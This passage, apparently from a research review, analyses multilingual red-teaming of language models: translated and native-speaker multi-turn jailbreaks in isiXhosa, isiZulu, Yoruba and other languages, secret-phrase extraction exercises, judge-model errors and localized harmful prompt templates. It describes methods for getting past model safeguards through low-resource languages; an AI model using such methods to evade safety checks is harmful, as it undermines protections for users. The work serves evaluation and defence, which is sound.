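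The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. A program sent the messages of each conversation in a fixed order, whatever the target replied. No attacker model wrote or planned anything, so this half of the study tests how well human attacks work after translation.

Single questions rarely drew harmful answers. DeepSeek was the only model to give them more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight questions) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). Every model gave the fewest harmful answers in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Language had a clearer effect on how often the answers were unrelated to the question.

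The conversations worked much better. The table shows the average ASR across the seven models and three measures of how well the translated prompts matched the originals. BLEU counts exact word sequences the two texts share, METEOR also counts synonyms and other forms of a word, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meaning. All three have a maximum of 1.

| Language | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore | ASR | Range across models |
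|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | – | 72.7% | 52.7–83.6% |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 69.4% | 60.0–78.2% |
| Kiswahili | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 62.3% | 41.8–70.9% |
| isiZulu | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 49.1% | 21.8–58.2% |
| isiXhosa | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 45.7% | 21.8–58.2% |

This comparison between languages is fair because each figure covers the same 55 conversations with the same seven models. The 27-point drop from English to isiXhosa is far too large to be due to chance.

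The cause of the drop is less certain. Marx and Dunaiski report correlations between translation scores and attack success of 0.87 for BERTScore, 0.91 for METEOR and 0.92 for BLEU. These high correlations probably rest on only four points, one for each translated language. Correlating the averages in the table gives similar values, from 0.87 to 0.94, and a correlation between four points has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

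The scores also match the results less closely than the correlations suggest. From Afrikaans to Kiswahili, BLEU falls by 0.15 and the ASR by 7 points. From Kiswahili to isiXhosa, BLEU falls by only 0.04, but the ASR falls by almost 17 points. Part of the reason may be that the target models, like Google Translate, handle isiXhosa worse than Kiswahili because there is much less isiXhosa text online.

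### What the native speakers did

Marx and Dunaiski recruited three native speakers for each language except Kiswahili, which had one, and all were fluent in English. They corrected the machine-translated opening message of a conversation and sent it to the target. They then wrote their own messages, using the first five messages of the English conversation as a guide and adapting to the target's replies. They could send up to ten messages, and they decided for themselves whether the target had produced something harmful. Three testers also attacked the models in English.

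| Language | Machine replay | Human testers | Gain (points) | Gain compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 | – |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 | +4.7 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 | −14.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 | −2.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 | −3.0 |

Marx and Dunaiski argue that the gains in isiXhosa and isiZulu confirm that poor translation had held the attacks back. But besides improving the language, the native speakers could rephrase, change direction or stop once the attack had worked, whereas a fixed script continues with its next message even if the target has refused or misunderstood the last one.

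### Is translation quality the critical factor?

Human testers gained 15.3 points in English, where there was no translation to correct, which gives some idea of how much these other advantages help. If adapting to the replies helps as much in isiXhosa and isiZulu, it would account for the whole gain in both languages.

The gap between languages leads to the same conclusion. With machine translation, isiXhosa trailed English by 27 points and isiZulu by 24. When native speakers attacked, the gaps were 30 and 26 points. If bad translation had caused most of these gaps, native speakers should have narrowed them.

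Afrikaans is also hard to reconcile with the claim. It had the largest gain of any language, even though its machine translations were the best and correcting them should have helped least. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the gain to conversational adaptation and culturally relevant wording.

English started closer to 100% than isiXhosa did, which left less room for improvement. Because the starting rates were so different, a gain of 15 points may not be equivalent in the two languages, but comparing the odds of success makes the difference between the languages larger. The odds became 2.8 times as high in English and only about 1.6 to 1.7 times as high in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

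The human results are too uncertain to show that translation quality is unimportant, mainly because the testers differed so much from one another. Individual success rates ranged from 36.7% to 74.1% in isiXhosa and from 29.2% to 78.8% in isiZulu. The isiZulu average implies that the third tester reached about 77%. Without the weakest tester, isiZulu would have gained about 29 points, almost twice as much as English.

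This spread suggests that the standard error of the human average is about 11 points in isiXhosa and 16 points in isiZulu, so a three-point difference from the English gain means very little. The Kiswahili result is even less reliable because it comes from one person, who held ten conversations with each of three models and may have been a poor attacker.

The comparison is also flawed because the native speakers attacked only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, while the machine figures are averages over all seven models. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was generally the hardest to attack, would raise the machine rate in isiXhosa to 49.7% and reduce the human gain from 12.3 points to 8.3. But the machine average also includes GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the easiest to attack, so the overall effect is unclear. Comparing human and machine attacks on the same three models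 would remove the problem.

The two halves also used different judges. In the machine-translated half, annotators judged answers that had been translated back into English. In the human half, the testers judged their own success and might have been generous, which could have inflated the gains in every language, including English.

### Which figures to use

The paper's abstract reports that the average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8% with human testers. The 59.8% is a simple average of the five languages, including English. Calculated the same way, the human testers' average is 72.1%, which makes the gain 12.3 points instead of 16. The 75.8% probably gives more weight to languages with more conversations, such as Afrikaans. The average gain for the four African languages alone is 11.5 points, which is less than the gain in English.

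The paper's conclusion reports a human success rate of 77.1%, with gains of 28.6 points in isiXhosa and 30.6 in isiZulu. These gains are more than twice those in the results section and seem to come from an appendix table that breaks the results down by model. The table's isiXhosa and isiZulu averages match the best tester in each language, while its English average matches the weakest English tester. Comparing the languages using this table would therefore greatly overstate how much native speakers helped in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

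In earlier comparisons by Deng and colleagues and by Singhania and colleagues, machine translation did about as well as human translation, so these studies don't support the claim either. But they covered only single questions and opening messages, and neither included isiXhosa.

### Unrelated answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu

The machine-translated conversations in isiXhosa and isiZulu drew more unrelated and nonsensical answers than those in the other languages. This finding is more secure because it doesn't depend on the small human sample. Marx and Dunaiski sensibly conclude that the lower success rates in those two languages don't show stronger safeguards.

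They attribute the unrelated answers to poor translation, but a target model can also give them in response to good isiXhosa. Akinode and colleagues' single questions allow a rough check of this, because native speakers had corrected the machine translations. The table shows how often three models deflected these questions, usually with an off-target answer.

| Model | English | Kiswahili | isiXhosa |
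|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 8% | 44% |

Marx and Dunaiski also tested GPT-4o, which gave unrelated answers much more often in isiXhosa than in Kiswahili, even with corrected prompts. Better translation would probably not have eliminated all of these answers. However, GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, and the researchers did not check its isiXhosa labels against human ones.

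The models in Marx and Dunaiski's study are several generations old, so their exact success rates are a poor guide to those of current models. In Akinode and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 11% of the isiXhosa questions and GPT-5.2 to 1%. But the 44% for Claude Sonnet 5 shows that a newer model can still have trouble with isiXhosa, or at least fail to refuse clearly in it.

### Separating language from adaptation

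A variant of the test proposed for MM-ART would measure the effect of language alone. The same adaptive attacker, either a person or a model, would write in English in every conversation, and Google Translate would translate its messages into isiXhosa. In half of the conversations, a native speaker would correct the wording of the translated messages before they were sent to the target, without adding ideas or changing the approach.

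Everything else would stay the same, including the goals, the targets, the maximum number of messages and the translation of the replies. Native speakers who didn't know which messages had been corrected would judge the answers.

Replaying fixed conversations with and without the same corrections would complete the picture. The table shows the four conditions.

| | Machine translation | Corrected by a native speaker |
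|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | Marx and Dunaiski's machine replay | Effect of better language alone |
| Adaptive attacker | Effect of adaptation alone | Both together |

The effects of adaptation and correction may not be additive. Adaptation could help more when the translation is bad, because the attacker can rephrase a message that the target has misinterpreted. Correction could help an adaptive attacker more, because that attacker's success depends on the target interpreting a series of new messages correctly. Marx and Dunaiski's human testers are close to the last condition, but their study has no equivalent of the other two.

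If corrected and uncorrected messages from the adaptive attacker did about equally well, the attacker's language would matter much less than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. If correction raised the ASR by 20 points, they would be largely right. If the unrelated answers disappeared after correction, the translator caused them. If they remained, the likelier cause is the target's own weak isiXhosa.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the human half of the original study. If correction raised the ASR from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 independent conversations in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same starting points in both conditions would reduce this number somewhat. The experiment would also need several native speakers per language, although differences in persuasive skill should matter less if the speakers only correct the text.

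### Human testers in Singapore's exercises

No study found so far has compared an attacker model with native speakers in a low-resource language, using the same targets and goals. Cost is probably one reason. Anyanwu and colleagues note that qualified human testers are particularly scarce for languages such as Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The largest multilingual exercises with human testers, held in Singapore, compared attacks in English with attacks in the testers' own languages but included no automated attackers.

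Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the first exercise in late 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Most specialized in language or culture rather than AI. They wrote prompts as ordinary users would and flagged answers they considered biased. Trained annotators then decided whether to accept each flag.

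The annotators accepted 49.2% of 829 flagged answers in English and 67.2% of 1,380 in the regional languages. These percentages leave out the attempts that the testers didn't flag, so they are not attack success rates. The higher figure for the regional languages could mean the models were more biased in them, or that the testers recognised bias more reliably in their own language. The two sets of answers also had different annotators.

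IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the results. This makes the models' safety harder to measure, but it is to be expected if fluent writers make better attackers. Because the same people were probably more fluent in Korean or Thai than in English, the exercise can't separate the effect of their fluency from any weakness of the models in those languages.

The second exercise, in January 2026, was better controlled. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 testers from 14 countries attacked seven simulated apps in English and localised versions in their own language. The languages included Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Each app held a secret phrase, and an attack succeeded if the tester extracted it. A computer can check the phrase, so scoring doesn't require a judge who reads Khmer.

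The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, by the general type of weakness they exploited.

| Type of weakness | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven understanding across languages | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sensitivity to unusual forms of text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Social and cultural appeals | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Instructions that compete with the app's own | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The largest difference was in unusual forms of text, which require little fluency. Social and cultural appeals, where native speakers should have had the greatest advantage, worked less often in the regional languages than in English. This is some evidence against the idea that native speakers help mainly by writing natural, persuasive language. However, the appeals differed between the two halves, as the successful English ones often imitated formal administrative commands, while the regional ones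 relied more on local customs and social situations.

The results may also reflect the apps more than the testers. Both underlying models were far smaller than the leading commercial models, at 27 billion parameters each, and some of the apps were deliberately given weak protection. A tester who found a way into an app in one language could also try the same idea in the other.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a short account of the first findings, describes a participant who spent 1.09 hours and tried 58 techniques before extracting the secret from an app in English. In Khmer, one simple question was enough. This is a single case, but an attacker model with basic Khmer could presumably have asked the same question.

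*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a separate exercise by government AI safety institutes and offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages and compared human evaluators with a judge model. Invented or meaningless output was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski's Kiswahili results may therefore also include some comprehension failures, although these were more noticeable in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

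## Telling a weak attack from a safe model

An attack in a low-resource language may be scored as a failure for several reasons. The target may have refused it, the prompt may not have conveyed the harmful request, the target may not have understood a prompt that did convey it (a comprehension failure), or the judge model may have failed to detect that the target complied. All of these lower the measured attack success rate (ASR), but only a refusal shows that the safety training worked.

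One way to keep them apart is to write the ASR as a product of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well:

ASR = P(conveyed) × P(understood) × P(complied) × P(detected)

The table compares two invented languages, with a judge that detects every harmful answer.

| Step | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt conveys the request | 95% | 60% |
| Target understands it | 95% | 60% |
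| Target complies | 30% | 60% |
| ASR | 27.1% | 21.6% |

Language B looks safer, although its target complies twice as often with the requests it understands. If better translation and a newer target raised the top two figures for B to 95%, its ASR would rise to 54%, even though the target would still comply with the same share of the requests it understood.

A tester who knows how often prompts are conveyed and understood can calculate the compliance rate from the attack success rate. If both probabilities are 60% and 21.6% of attacks succeed, dividing 21.6% by 0.60 × 0.60 gives a compliance rate of 60%. But the result is sensitive to errors in the two probabilities. If the tester had put both at 70%, the calculated compliance rate would be 44%.

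The formula is also a simplification, because a target sometimes gives a harmful answer to a prompt it has misread, and a judge sometimes flags a harmless answer.

### Comprehension failure in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Anyanwu and colleagues measured comprehension directly in their October 2026 study of six models. They took 172 English prompts from existing test sets, adapted them to Nigeria, and wrote another 228 about local harms, such as election misinformation and ethnic stereotypes. They sent all 400 to each model in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with local languages. The harmful purpose was explicit in every prompt.

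Poor translation is unlikely to explain much of the paper's results. For Yoruba, a native-speaking linguist corrected drafts from Google Translate, checking the grammar, the phrasing and whether the harmful intent was preserved. A native speaker translated the Pidgin prompts from scratch. P(conveyed) is therefore probably high, but the paper doesn't report an independent rating of the finished translations from which to estimate it.

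Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 120 answers from each model. They marked whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful, and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. The table gives the results for English, then Yoruba.

| Model | Refused | ASR | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
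| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |

Anyanwu and colleagues report that refusals fell from up to 69% in English to as few as 0% in Yoruba, but these two figures come from different models. Gemini, which refused 69% in English, still refused 55% in Yoruba. The largest fall for any single model was GPT-4o Mini's, from 47% to 1%.

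They also define a cross-lingual safety gap, which is the ASR in a language minus the ASR in English. A positive gap means the model is more vulnerable in that language. GPT-4o Mini had the largest positive gap in Yoruba, at 23 points, well outside the margin of error of about 11 points. It understood most of the prompts and almost never refused, so this is a real safety failure.

A negative gap is harder to interpret. Aya's ASR was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. Dividing each ASR by the share of prompts understood gives 88% in English and 89% in Yoruba, so Aya was about equally likely to comply in both languages when it understood a harmful request. Gemini also had a lower ASR in Yoruba, but it understood 92% of the prompts and refused more than half, which is good evidence of safety.

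The attack success rate can be misleading on its own. Qwen gave harmful answers to 1% of the Yoruba prompts and 28% of the Pidgin ones, but it understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts and 87% of the Pidgin ones. We can therefore infer almost nothing about its safeguards in Yoruba from the difference in harmful answers.

Equal ASRs can also hide a difference between languages. For prompts about cultural stereotypes, the average ASR across the six models was 26% in both English and Yoruba. But the models understood 91% of these prompts in English and only 50% in Yoruba, so they probably complied with a much larger share of the prompts they understood in Yoruba than in English.

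The comprehension scores also have problems. Annotators judged that GPT-4o Mini understood half of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators may have scored those refusals as showing no understanding because they were so brief. If so, dividing by comprehension would exaggerate how often it complied in English.

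Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%. One of its typical failures was to repeat the prompt word for word, and a repeated insult might count as harmful. Aya sometimes repeated a Yoruba greeting instead. The unrelated answers that Marx and Dunaiski reported in isiXhosa and isiZulu may partly be the same kind of failure.

Human review doesn't solve this problem unless the reviewers have a label for it. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that when government AI safety institutes ran a joint exercise in early 2025, many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. Even in French, one answer passed because the target had misread its instructions. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise, and they recommend separate labels for off-topic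 and meaningless answers.

### Separating the prompt, the language and the model

A statistical model can separate some of these causes without a native speaker reading every answer. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, borrowed one from educational testing, where researchers use it to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. Here, the students are language models, and a safe answer counts as correct:

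P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

- *θ* is the model's general safety, and *δ* adjusts it for the language.
- *β* is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- *γ* is the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts.
- *τ* is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in that language.
- *α* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

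The function σ turns the result into a probability. If *α* is 1 and the part in square brackets equals 2, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. A prompt with a *τ* of 3 in a given language would lower this to 27% in that language, without affecting other prompts.

The data can't fully separate *γ* from *τ*, because either could make every prompt in a language a little harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and kept *τ* close to zero for those prompts. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other values of *τ* towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger one.

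They applied this to the 315 MultiJail questions in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 commercial models at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each configuration. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million answers.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, and for 6 of the 16 models at standard settings. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English, 15.4% in Javanese and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier research.

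A failure to understand the language could produce this pattern, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for signs of it in Grok's answers. It found them in about 4% of Javanese answers and less than 1% of Bengali ones. Excluding those answers raised the Javanese rate only from 15.4% to 16.1%. The check counted any answer that engaged with the content as understood, so it could have missed cases where Grok misread the request. But the researchers also read 300 prompts and their answers from configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. For these models, the lower rates seem to reflect more refusals.

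The statistical model has no term for comprehension. If one target fails to understand Javanese and the judge scores its irrelevant answers as safe, *δ* rises just as it would if the target had better safety training in Javanese. If every target fails this way, *γ* falls and the whole language looks easy. The researchers excluded answers that the judge marked as invalid, and only 0.7% were invalid or missing, so poor comprehension probably mattered little for strong commercial models. For models like Qwen3 32B in Yoruba, it would make the results almost meaningless.

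This method finds mistranslated prompts more easily, because a bad translation affects every target that receives it and so produces an unusually large *τ* for that prompt in that language. One native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into those languages. The 50 translations with the most extreme values of *τ* included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two poor translations expected by chance. In Bengali, for example, "drugs" became "medicine", and a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up.

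The judge rated only 43% of answers to the Bengali car question as safe, even though the question was harmless. This is probably because its scale had scores for refusing and for helping with something harmful, but none for a harmless answer to a harmless question. A prompt that loses its meaning can therefore raise the measured ASR, although in the simple product it should only lower it.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that it is a minor factor. That conclusion is reasonable for MultiJail, where native speakers wrote the translations and 89% of those rated were good or excellent. With so few bad translations, even a strong effect of quality would explain little of the variation. The finding may not hold for an attacker model that writes most of its prompts badly.

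A correct translation can also have a large *τ*. Among 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values, the native speakers judged that 12 involved something culturally foreign or less threatening in the target language, such as a US Social Security number. A tester can use the statistical model to choose which prompts to check, but a speaker of the language has to find out what went wrong.

### Back-translation and native-speaker ratings

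Testers who don't speak the language can use back-translation to check whether a prompt still conveys the request. They translate the prompt back into English and compare it with the original, either by eye or with an overlap score such as BLEU. However, a bad prompt can still get a good score.

The main reason is that translation systems smooth out clumsy sentences. Some errors also cancel out. A word-for-word translation of an English idiom may make no sense in Javanese, but translating it back word for word restores the idiom. If one system does both translations, it may turn its own wrong word back into the right one. Tone also disappears, since the familiar *kowe* and the polite *panjenengan* both come back as "you".

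Overlap scores can miss errors that a careful reader would catch. In the Malay part of the institutes' exercise, a request to forge handwriting became a request to copy it, because the translation used the more neutral verb *menyalin*. If this were the only change in a ten-word prompt, nine of the ten words would still match. A natural translation could score lower if its back-translation used different English words, even though it is the better prompt. Marx and Dunaiski selected their prompts partly by BLEU, so they may have kept some that read badly and discarded some good ones.

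No study found so far compares back-translation scores with native speakers' ratings of harmful prompts. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested four programs that score a translation directly against the English. The scores' average rank correlation with native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. The researchers point out that the scores were no less reliable in Bengali, the language with the least text of the three. But the scores weren't very reliable in any of the languages. The small number of bad translations may again partly explain the low correlations.

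Native-speaker ratings are better, and they can reveal problems in data that researchers have trusted for years. In MultiJail, raters found 40 translations that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. Many of the studies described earlier used MultiJail's prompts as their example of good human translation.

Each language had only one rater, so nobody knows how far a different speaker would have agreed. The five-point scale also combined fluency with faithfulness. Separate ratings would be more useful for red-teaming, because a sentence's fluency doesn't show how well it conveys the request.

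### How reliable judge models are outside English

If the judge misses harmful answers, the target looks safer than it is, however good the prompts were. The Japanese part of the institutes' exercise shows how large this effect can be. Human annotators and a judge model labelled 400 answers from each of two targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers according to humans | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
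| Unsafe answers according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |

The judge never flagged an answer that the humans had accepted, so all of its errors made the targets look safer. It missed about half of the unsafe answers from one target and almost two thirds of those from the other. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often.

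A judge can evidently do badly even in a high-resource language. Of the ten languages, Japanese had the most disagreement between humans and the judge (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%), while Kiswahili had less than 5%. These rates seem to include disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal, so they don't directly measure errors in the ASR.

Disagreement most often arose when a target opened with a warning but gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. This had little to do with language. Other errors were more specific to the language. In Farsi, for example, refusals often came in the middle of an answer, after an explanation, and the judge detected them only when they came at the start.

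Testers can also check whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, did this with six judge models, using 356 English questions and answers put into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. On answers about regulated subjects such as finance, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 out of a possible 1.

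The two figures differ so much because nearly all the verdicts were "safe". If a judge flagged a random 2% of answers in each of two languages, its verdicts would match 96% of the time by chance. Alpha can also be misleadingly low when one label is this common, as the researchers acknowledge, so it's best to report both. For answers about violence and other obvious harms, four of the six judges had an alpha of at least 0.75. But a judge that makes the same mistake in every language would also score well, so a comparison with human labels is still necessary.

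Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison for GPT-5.2, using 30 answers per language. The model agreed with one human evaluator on 93% of all answers and with the other on 97%, and it agreed with both on every Swahili answer. But native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For Swahili, the evaluators read Google's English translations, so they could have missed the same things as the judge.

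The researchers also compared GPT-5.2 as a safety judge with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9,450 answers. Their verdicts differed 16.0% of the time in Javanese and 9.5% in English. Using Claude instead of GPT-5.2 as the judge raised GPT-4o-mini's measured rate of unsafe answers across all the languages from 6.6% to 9.7%.

Many researchers don't check their judge models in low-resource languages, where checks are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings, most of them on subjects other than safety. Researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language in 23 of the papers, but sometimes that language was English. Eight papers included no such comparison, and three of those covered low-resource languages.

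STING's human-validated judges gave good results even in Telugu, but a judge that does well on one task may not do well on others. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared judge models with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The rank correlation was 0.46 for grammar. For whether the text was correct Bashkir, it was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. A judge that can recognise a harmful answer may therefore be unable to tell whether the attacker's prompt was well written.

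Testers can partly correct for a judge's misses by having native speakers relabel a sample of answers. The sample must include answers the judge marked safe, since these contain the misses. If there are no false alarms, testers can get the corrected rate by dividing the judge's ASR by the share of harmful answers it detects. In the Japanese test, this share was 51% for one target and 37% for the other. Using 51% to correct both would put the second target's ASR at 5.4% instead of 7.5%, so each target needs its own sample.

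### Using harmless requests as a control

Testers can also estimate how often an attack's meaning reaches the target and is understood by sending harmless requests the same way. For each harmful prompt, the attacker would write a harmless one of similar length and difficulty, and the same translator would translate it. A target has little reason to refuse a request to swap lunch shifts, so the share of relevant answers estimates P(conveyed) × P(understood). In Language B, only about 36% of the answers would be relevant, so the tester would have reason not to trust the low ASR.

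This estimate would be rough because harmful requests may contain slang or technical terms that everyday messages don't, and an attacker that partly refuses to write attacks may write the harmless messages better. Running the same control in English would show how often the target gives irrelevant answers when language isn't a problem. Talokar and colleagues' harmless agent tasks served a similar purpose.

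For multi-turn attacks, the control should be a conversation of the same length. If a target understands each message 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will understand every message in 77% of five-message conversations. At 80% per message, the figure drops to 33%. A target that understands most single questions could therefore misunderstand at least one message in most conversations, and a tester looking only at the ASR might mistake this for resistance to persuasion.

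## Supplying language and local knowledge from outside the attacker

An attacker model that writes poor Javanese may also have little knowledge of Java, but the two problems are separate. A model could write the lunch-shift message in perfect Javanese and still give a reason that belongs in an American office. Another could give a better reason, such as helping a neighbour prepare a *slametan* (a communal meal), but use the wrong word for "you".

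Testers can make up for an attacker's weak language skills or lack of local knowledge with material from elsewhere. Local knowledge is easier to supply because, unlike a command of Javanese, it can be written down in English and put in the attacker's instructions. BabelSafe, for example, drew its safety rules from national laws and policies.

Most tests still lack both the language and the local knowledge. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts and that institutions in richer countries create the great majority of these datasets.

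### Building tests from fact-checks

Fact-checkers record the false stories that circulate in a country. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) used these records to test whether models would help spread disinformation. They collected 9,815 articles about false or misleading claims from seven fact-checking sites. The articles covered India in English and Hindi, and the United States in English and Spanish.

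A program grouped similar claims into 501 narratives. GPT-4o turned each narrative into a knowledge graph, a map of the people, places and organisations involved and the links between them. It then used the graph to write a request for a misleading social-media post. GPT-4o also scored each request for harmfulness, and the system rewrote those that scored too low. Finally, a researcher who knew the language and the country read every request.

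The researchers tested four models and compared three ways of giving the attacker the claims. The average ASR was 60% with a single claim, 69% with a whole group, and 74% with the graph. The improvement was largest for Hindi requests to Llama-3.1-70B, where the ASR rose from 56% to 77% to 93%. On the smallest target, Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was lower with the graph (31%) than with a single claim (40%).

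All three versions used real local claims, so the experiment shows that organising the material helps, but it doesn't test whether local material works better than what the attacker could have invented. That would require a comparison with an attacker that had no fact-checks, or one that translated American stories into Hindi. GPT-4o also wrote the requests and was one of the targets, so those requests had already passed its own safeguards once. But the results were similar when a Llama model wrote them.

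The graphs are more useful for separating language from local knowledge. None of the five people who appeared most often in the Indian graphs were among the top five in the American ones, but within each country, the lists for the two languages overlapped strongly. A tester who translated American stories into Hindi would therefore have the wrong politicians, while Indian stories in English would supply much of what a Hindi test needs. Indonesian fact-checks might do the same for Javanese, although they would miss stories that circulate only in Javanese.

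Fact-checks are available for more than 70 countries, but they help only with disinformation and don't improve the attacker's writing much. GPT-4o still had to write the Hindi requests itself, which it can do well. Cuevas and colleagues leave low-resource languages to future work.

### Filling templates with local detail

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, cover far more languages by breaking each request into parts. Their system starts from 200 harmful English requests in a public test set, HarmBench, and produces versions in 60 languages:

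1. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, finds the few words that make a request harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks.
2. Gemma translates the rest of the sentence and leaves the blanks in place.
3. Gemma fills the blanks in the tested language. Generic harmful words give a "translated" version, local names and terms give a "localized" version, and harmless words give a control.

Gemma translates a sentence with the harmful words removed, so it refuses less often than a model translating the whole request. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks the text along the way.

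The local names come from a "cultural card", a list of groups, organisations, events and public figures for each language. Gemma wrote the cards and Gemini Flash 3.6 checked them. The researchers reviewed cards only for a few languages they knew. In a larger collection of training prompts that they built the same way, the lists had between 19 entries (Swahili) and 68. Yoruba had 27, Amharic had 28, and Zulu had no card. But Russian had only 21, so the length of a list doesn't simply follow the amount of text online in that language.

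Local detail did not generally make the attacks stronger. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared matched prompts, the localized version had a lower average ASR than the translated one on five of seven leading open models. But there were some large differences between languages. The table shows the ASR for translated prompts, then localized ones.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
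|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all languages | 5.3% → 2.6% | 4.2% → 2.5% | 1.9% → 1.8% |
| Hausa | 11.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 10.2% | 11.1% → 38.6% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% → 17.9% | 4.1% → 5.8% | 15.5% → 21.2% |
| Amharic | 9.6% → 9.4% | 4.7% → 0.9% | 3.7% → 17.2% |

In the full results, the localized prompts had a higher ASR than the generic ones on seven of the eight models in Hausa, five in Yoruba and one in Amharic. This could mean that safety training has missed many local harms in Hausa, but the table doesn't compare matched prompts. The system found a suitable local name for only about a quarter of the templates, so the localized prompts cover a different mix of requests. A local slur or extremist group can also make a request more serious than the generic version.

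The better reason to use local detail is that it exposes different weaknesses. When the researchers changed only the words in the blanks, prompts with local and generic words succeeded about equally often. But of the requests that worked with at least one kind of word, fewer than half worked with both. A tester who used only translated prompts would have missed the requests that worked only with local words.

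Some of this difference is probably unrelated to local knowledge. Even when two generic versions of a template differed only in the words filling the blanks, a target often answered one and refused the other. Testing only one version of each template missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. To isolate the effect of local names, researchers should compare the overlap between local and generic versions with the overlap between two sets of generic versions.

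### Designing a test for each country

A template keeps the structure of the English request, so it can't produce requests about harms that have no English equivalent. Korean tenants, for example, often pay a very large deposit called *jeonse* instead of monthly rent, and criminals have built frauds around it. A translated list of American scams would not include these frauds.

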